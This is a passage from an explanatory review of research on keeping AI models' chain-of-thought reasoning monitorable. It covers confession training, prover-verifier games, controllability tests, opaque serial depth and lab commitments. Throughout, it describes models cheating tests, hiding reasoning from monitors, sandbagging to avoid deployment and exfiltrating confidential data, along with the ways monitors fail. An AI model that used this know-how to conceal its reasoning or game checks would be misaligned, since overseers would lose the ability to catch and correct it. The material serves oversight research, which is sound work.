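| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
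| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |

The tax almost disappeared, although the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, so a faithful translation could replace the solver's argument with a tidier one that played no part in finding the answer. The new argument may help a reader check the answer, but it would not reveal that the solver had cheated.

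During training, a convincing translation of a wrong answer lost reward. In use there is no answer key, so the translator writes an argument for whatever answer it receives. In this test, 43% of the solver's answers were wrong.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that the form of the game used at OpenAI has important theoretical limitations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people can get even a prescribed check wrong. It also describes self-proving models, which have to convince a fixed, handwritten verifier each time they answer a question. This avoids relying on a learned verifier, but it only works for questions where someone can write a reliable one.

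### Confessions with a reward of their own

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward candour. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.

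The confession never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps the reward it gained and can earn more by admitting what it did. If admitting it lowered the reward for the answer, training would teach the model to hide its cheating, as OpenAI's penalty on the chain of thought did. If admitting it raised that reward, the model might gain by misbehaving in ways that are easy to confess. With separate rewards, cheating and honestly reporting it can both score well, so they are not in conflict as the Google DeepMind framework defines conflict.

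This removes a reason to lie, but a model could still try to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be easier. If an honest program has a 10% chance of passing its tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward on average. If a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge 50% of the time, an honest admission earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time. That should be likely, because a model that cheated can point to the cheat, and the judge then has only one specific claim to check.

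OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence regardless of its actual length. The judge became worse at noticing when sentences were the wrong length. But the same judge scored the model's confessions, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that a flawed judge can still teach honesty, because the researchers could check the confessions by counting the words.

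In tests designed to provoke various kinds of misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. If this is a share of all answers, as OpenAI's wording suggests, then the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion rather than deceit.

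Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After the training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction and less likely to write that it was unsure. Some of this gain may reflect greater thoroughness more than greater honesty.

Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, where the researchers told the model that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not clearly say that it had done so to stay below the limit, and an overseer would want to know that motive even more than the score.

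### Faults that the judge cannot confirm

The judge of a confession has no answer key, so it rewards an account that seems accurate and well supported. OpenAI considers this a strength because developers can use the method on any training task, including those where nobody knows whether the model followed its instructions. But the judge has to infer what happened from the evidence it has.

A comment on a forum copy of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues explains that this could fail when a model does something wrong that people would find hard to notice, such as tampering with a measurement. When asked for a confession, the model might report that nothing went wrong, because that is what a person would conclude from the obvious signs. Checking that claim would be as hard as checking the original work.

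The earlier calculation gives the same result. Honesty earns more reward only when the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. For a miscounted sentence, the judge accepts an admission nearly 100% of the time once the confession points out the mistake. For a subtle fault, the judge might accept a denial 99% of the time but an admission only 90% of the time, because it sometimes fails to understand the explanation, and denial would then earn more. The incentive to be honest is therefore weakest for the faults that overseers are least able to find themselves.

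Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may answer honestly about the instructions it lists but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought might reveal. On many of OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although some of those tests measure the influence of hints rather than wrongdoing. But confessions still worked when the model had written no chain of thought, so they might remain useful if reasoning becomes unreadable.

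Even with separate rewards, confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out. That paper instead puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model works. A model rewarded for concealing things in its answers could also begin to conceal them in its confessions. *AuditBench* (2026) found that researchers could train models to admit their hidden behaviours less often. Confessions therefore need the same protection from accidental penalties as a chain of thought.

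### Reasoning that predicts other answers

A more direct check compares what a model writes with what it does. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards reasoning that helps a second model, called the simulator, predict how the first would answer an altered question.

One version adds a cue to a two-option question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The model answers the question with and without the cue. The simulator reads the reasoning and answer the model gave with the cue, then predicts the answer it gave without it. The reasoning helps the simulator only if it mentions the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer and claims no influence when it didn't.

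If the simulator's prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to describe the cue's influence openly. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads to the right prediction. Training then makes the successful version more probable and the original less so. This was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

The reward is based on the model's own answer to the altered question, which the researchers can observe, so they don't need to know the right answer or rely on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. On a set of logic problems, training raised the share of gpt-oss-120b's cue-driven answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to attribute every answer to the cue. The improvement carried over to new cues and other datasets, and training usually lowered accuracy by only one or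 two points.

Like reward description training, this method makes an influence visible without removing it. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion but justified agreeing with her by saying the offence was minor. After training, it still agreed with her, but wrote that it would normally say it was wrong and would adjust its response to match her view.

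### Predictable answers and untested influences

In a second version, Hase and Potts used more varied changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. They also gave a simulator the model's original answer without its reasoning. On two of the four datasets, this simulator improved too, and that accounted for the gain. There, the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning becoming more informative. Without this comparison, a developer could mistake more consistent behaviour for more open reasoning.

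Models also learned to report some influences much better than others. Hase and Potts scored the simulator on both detecting a cue's influence and avoiding false alarms. For a large Qwen3 model, the score rose from 34% to 72% with cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking one option as incorrect. Training on cues did not carry over to the more varied changes, nor did training on those changes carry over to cues. A model trained this way might therefore fail to mention a bias that its developer never thought to test for.

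The method can only use altered situations that a developer can create. An overseer would most like to know what a model would do if it were sure nobody was checking. A developer can write a prompt describing that situation, but the model may recognise it as a test, as o3 sometimes did during its capabilities training. The answer would then show how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and training would reward reasoning that predicts that behaviour instead.

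## Should labs keep reasoning readable on purpose?

Confessions and prover-verifier games are meant to make a model's text more informative than ordinary training would. A less ambitious policy is to avoid spoiling reasoning that overseers can already use. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider readability whenever they decide how to build or train a model. The group includes researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who wrote in a personal capacity.

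Their case has four premises: written reasoning reveals misbehaviour now, ordinary development choices could stop it from doing so, developers might not notice the loss, and preventing it would require small enough sacrifices to be worthwhile. Evidence from 2026 has greatly strengthened the second premise. It has also weakened the first, because the newest models need to write down less of their reasoning and have more control over what they write.

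### What a monitor needs from the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between reasoning that a model has to write down, because the task is too hard to do otherwise, and reasoning that it writes down out of habit. A model no longer needs to write down its reasoning once it can do the task without writing. It can lose the habit sooner, for example because a developer rewards brevity or because the model detects that someone is reading.

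A monitor can be useful even though, as critics point out, reasoning traces often leave out things that influenced the answer. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor detects 40% of harmful attempts from their reasoning but also flags 1% of harmless ones. About one flagged attempt in 26 is then harmful, so a reviewer has to read about 26 transcripts on average to find a harmful one, instead of 1,000.

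The same monitor misses 60% of harmful attempts, so an unflagged transcript is weak evidence that a model is safe. This is why Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of security. They trust monitoring more when the dangerous task is too hard to do without written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a long commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, objects to that argument too. A harmful task may require written reasoning without requiring any that looks harmful, just as someone plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police will read by writing down train times and leaving out the plot. Korbak and colleagues accept that a harmful task could be like this.

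A monitor that sees a model's actions as well as its reasoning can check one against the other. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many of the most destructive kinds of misbehaviour. Actions reveal much less when a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, because the result looks the same as a lack of ability. Reasoning is therefore most useful for detecting misbehaviour that looks like honest failure, but a model can often misbehave in this way without much planning.

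### How quickly models gained control of their reasoning

A model that can shape its reasoning at will could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and published a test of it in March 2026, described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, which combine problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain keyword. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

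The controllability scores of 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

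They did not. Six months later, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported these results for newer models:

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions obeyed in OpenAI's test, for reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions obeyed in AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics time horizon without a chain of thought | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

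The time horizon in the last row is how long people take to solve competition problems that a model solves half of the time without writing any reasoning. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

The examples in the system card show why 60.9% is not an estimate of how often Astra could hide a plan. In one, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It wrote out the whole calculation that way, and a monitor could still have followed it. In another, Astra was asked which official was called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This is real concealment, but Astra only had to remember a name. Obeying the same instruction during a long calculation would be far harder.

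Reinforcement learning reduced controllability in OLMo but increased it in Astra, and this reversal is more worrying than the score. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning through grading, and it noticed that controllability rose along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning.

### Causes that a ban on grading does not reach

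Astra is a good test of whether leaving reasoning ungraded is enough to keep it readable. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has tried not to grade reasoning since its first reasoning model. Apart from accidents such as the one with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it seems to have succeeded, yet monitorability still fell. Someone could reasonably conclude that the argument over grading has distracted developers from larger causes of the decline.

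Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other models, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining, the stage where models learn to imitate text, lets them do more without writing anything down.

The last of these is especially hard to avoid. Developers measure pretraining by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning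 and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post from December, compiles more evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability. Imitation learning is designed to reduce perplexity, and developers are unlikely to stop doing that. A rule about grading can protect a model's habit of reasoning in writing, but it can't make written reasoning necessary for tasks the model can do without it.

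OpenAI's ordinary tests, in which nobody asked the model to hide anything, fit this explanation fairly well. Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's mostly because it was shorter, and sometimes empty. The gap largely closed in three of the test environments when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length. It remained in two others, where the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning justified them without mentioning the change.

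*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater ability explains the whole decline. It puts the expected time horizon without written reasoning at 5 to 9 minutes for a model of Astra's general ability, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes. The decline was also concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. However, contamination could explain the unexpectedly long time horizon, and differences in the tests' reasoning requirements could explain some of the concentration.

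The ban on grading is still useful because direct grading would add another cause of decline and make the existing causes harder to separate. OpenAI can look for other explanations of Astra's behaviour partly because it has good reason to rule out direct grading.

Selection between training runs is another cause that the ban does not cover. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility when they warned about fixing the flaws that a monitor finds. Suppose that a set of training tasks has 100 loopholes. When models exploit them, they mention 50 in their reasoning and never mention the other 50. The developer reads the reasoning and closes 45 of the 50 that models mention. That leaves 55 loopholes, a large improvement, but the monitor can now reveal only 5 of them, or 9% instead of 50%. No grader has read the reasoning, yet most of the cheating that future models learn will go unmentioned. The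 developer should still close the 45 loopholes, but a low number of alarms afterward would not show that few loopholes remain.

### Latent reasoning and opaque serial depth

Unlike the causes so far, latent reasoning changes the structure of the model so that it has less need for text. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. To continue a calculation beyond the last layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. In latent reasoning, it passes its internal numbers back to the first layer instead. These numbers can carry much more information than a word, but people can't read them directly.

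A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, is a milder version that runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra and that it can greatly reduce the computing power each prompt needs.

Redwood Research has proposed a way to measure how far such designs go, adapted from work at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculation that a model can do without passing through readable text. To make this exact, Redwood breaks the model down into elementary operations that each combine two numbers into one. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

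layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, context is how many tokens the model can take in, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, which halves how many are left each round, so adding 8,192 numbers takes only 13 rounds.

A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. The table shows how different changes would affect this depth.

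| Change to the model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None, however much reasoning it writes | 8,600 |
| Twice the context | 8,700 |
| Twice the width | 9,000 |
| All layers run four times for each token | 34,400 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 8,600,000 |

Making a transformer wider hardly increases its depth, and Redwood found that the depth of open models has grown little in recent years. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Latent reasoning would be a sudden break from that history. Looping is harder to judge by name alone, because running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once.

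Developers can calculate the depth before training, when the design is still easy to change. However, the measure counts text as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish or taught the model to leave out its plans. A developer could therefore keep the depth low and still lose monitorability. The measure also doesn't distinguish between deep models that exchange text and those that exchange internal states. Redwood thinks it overstates the depth of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

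Whether looping contributed to Astra's decline is in dispute. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not account for the rise in controllability. But Astra's ability to reason without a chain of thought also changed, and the November study by Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve that ability. OpenAI could therefore be right about controllability even if looping made some written reasoning unnecessary.

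Delaney, Guest and Araujo wrote *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* for policymakers. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum post about the report, they say the most concerning way to lose monitorability is through architectures that don't use a chain of thought, because researchers still find internal states very hard to interpret. Terse or evasive reasoning still leaves researchers some text to study.

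### The size of the monitorability tax

The fourth premise is that developers can keep reasoning readable without giving up too much. Nobody has published a figure for what a leading developer would give up by rejecting latent reasoning or looping, and the existing estimates measure other things. In the small Python experiment, leaving the monitor out of the reward lowered the rate of honest success by 22 percentage points. The prover-verifier game lowered accuracy on school mathematics by about 20 points, while training a model to write reasoning that predicts its other answers usually lowered accuracy by only one or two.

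OpenAI has also used the term for extra computing time. Astra's reasoning is more informative when it is longer, so a developer might set the model to reason for longer than it needs to. Writing 3,000 tokens where 1,000 would be enough costs about three times as much. It also might not work, because a model made to write more might just add padding.

For a company with rivals, the main question is how far behind the tax would put it. Suppose an opaque design needs 20% less computing power for the same results. A developer that rejects it needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much computing power as a rival that adopts it. If the efficiency of the whole field triples every year, the delay is

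ln(1.25) / ln(3) ≈ 0.20 years

or about two and a half months. If the opaque design saved 75%, the delay would be 15 months, which few companies would accept voluntarily. Both savings and the rate of progress are invented for the example. They show why the argument that rivals will gain speed can't be dismissed or accepted without knowing the actual saving, which only the developers know.

Competition also limits what a single company can achieve. If one developer accepts the drawbacks of readable reasoning and loses customers to another that doesn't, the models in use may become less readable overall. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's Micah Carroll responded to Astra's results by calling for shared bounds on monitorability, to avoid a race to the bottom. An agreement would spread the drawbacks more evenly, but each company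 would need a way to check that the others were complying.

### Noticing the loss

Korbak and colleagues worried that monitorability could decline without developers knowing. OpenAI was able to measure the decline in Astra and announce it on the day of release, but only because Guan, Wang and colleagues had built a suite of tests the year before, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, partly in response to such warnings. Even with those tests, OpenAI could not say what had caused the decline, and the model was already finished.

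The decline appears in other tests too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) summarises AISI's tests of new models before release. AISI found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated when it warned of the problem in May.

Outsiders see much less of a model's reasoning than developers do. Apollo Research could compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol, because it lacked access to Sol's chain of thought. AISI was given summaries in place of Astra's hidden reasoning, and these were missing from up to 80% of the steps or outputs it examined on long simulated cyberattacks.

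*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to the reasoning and publish four indicators: whether the reasoning is natural, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much better the monitor performs with the reasoning than without it. The researchers audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none of the three covered the full set.

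### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Pachocki writes that the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning presentable, and secondarily to keep rivals from training on it. In March 2026, OpenAI promised to report controllability alongside monitorability in the system cards of its leading models. In September, it called preserving monitorability a core goal and said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit, but promised to share more about its approach in the following months.

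Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the next model has crossed the limit. The condition also lets OpenAI replace the chain of thought with other evidence, such as monitors that read internal activations or confessions. This exception is sensible if the replacement works, but OpenAI would decide whether it does.

Anthropic has said that it generally does not shape its models' reasoning directly in training, and that it aims to keep accidental exposure below 0.1% of episodes. According to draganover, both Anthropic and OpenAI are now discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

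Google DeepMind's researchers have contributed tools for making such decisions in advance. Their distinction between aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards helps a developer choose what to grade, and opaque serial depth helps it choose an architecture. Neither tool commits the company to staying within a limit. According to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, system cards from all three companies now discuss monitorability.

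The companies' common position is in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January by an industry body to which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong. It recommends four norms:

- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results where appropriate.
- All else equal, they should prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".
- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations, until other methods give as much insight.
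- They should let monitorability scores guide decisions about algorithms, data and architecture.

The phrase "all else equal" greatly weakens the second and third norms, because all else is seldom equal. A looped design appeals to a developer because it is cheaper to run. The Forum adds that broader considerations may override its recommendations, and that training reasoning directly could turn out to be the right choice if it makes models safer. OpenAI could therefore use looping in Astra eight months later without clearly breaking any of the four norms.

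Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's system card, calls for commitments that outsiders could check. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside body would verify the figures. It could do this without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

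Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence on monitorability about every six months and let outside experts run their own experiments. Some of these experiments would be stress tests, in which researchers try to get a model to complete a harmful side task without revealing it in its reasoning. They would begin with a simple request, then search for better prompts, then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model that is only prompted might hide how well it can conceal its reasoning.

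Finally, each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The proposal doesn't specify what that balance should be. Companies would lose some secrecy, which Redwood thinks the public interest justifies. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes a related legal argument that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that gains in ability should not reduce scrutability.

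### The choices open to a developer

Leaving reasoning ungraded is the easiest option to justify. It preserves evidence that the developer may need later, and the developer loses little by it when there is another way to improve behaviour, such as fixing a faulty test. Korbak and colleagues do not want it to become an absolute rule. They think a developer might reasonably reward sound reasoning if doing so made a model much better behaved and slightly harder to monitor. However, reading the reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether the model is better behaved, so the developer would first need other evidence of the improvement.

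A developer that trains against a monitor can at least keep a different monitor and some hidden tests out of training, as the coding experiments suggested. Developers can also train directly for informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues used one such method to undo some of the damage from training against a monitor. It also worked on models that had become less monitorable through compressed reasoning or training on invented documents, and it even helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. If this holds for much larger models, some losses will be reversible. The method can't make a model write down steps it no longer needs, although it might restore the habit.

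Publishing measurements is useful whichever of these a developer chooses. It doesn't affect training, and it gives rivals and regulators some basis for agreeing on a limit. A limit is most credible if the company sets it before it knows the next model's score. OpenAI had already paid to train Astra by the time it measured the model's monitorability, and it released Astra because other tests showed that the model respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did.

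The remaining choice is to accept the loss of readable reasoning and rely on other evidence. This may be tolerable for tasks where actions reveal the harm. OpenAI found that monitors reading only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but some of that improvement was misleading. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, quoted by The Stack, sees no good substitute at present for reading the reasoning to detect deliberate underperformance and other faults that look like honest mistakes. A developer that gives up readable reasoning before it has a substitute would have to limit what it lets the model do, or slow down. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general.
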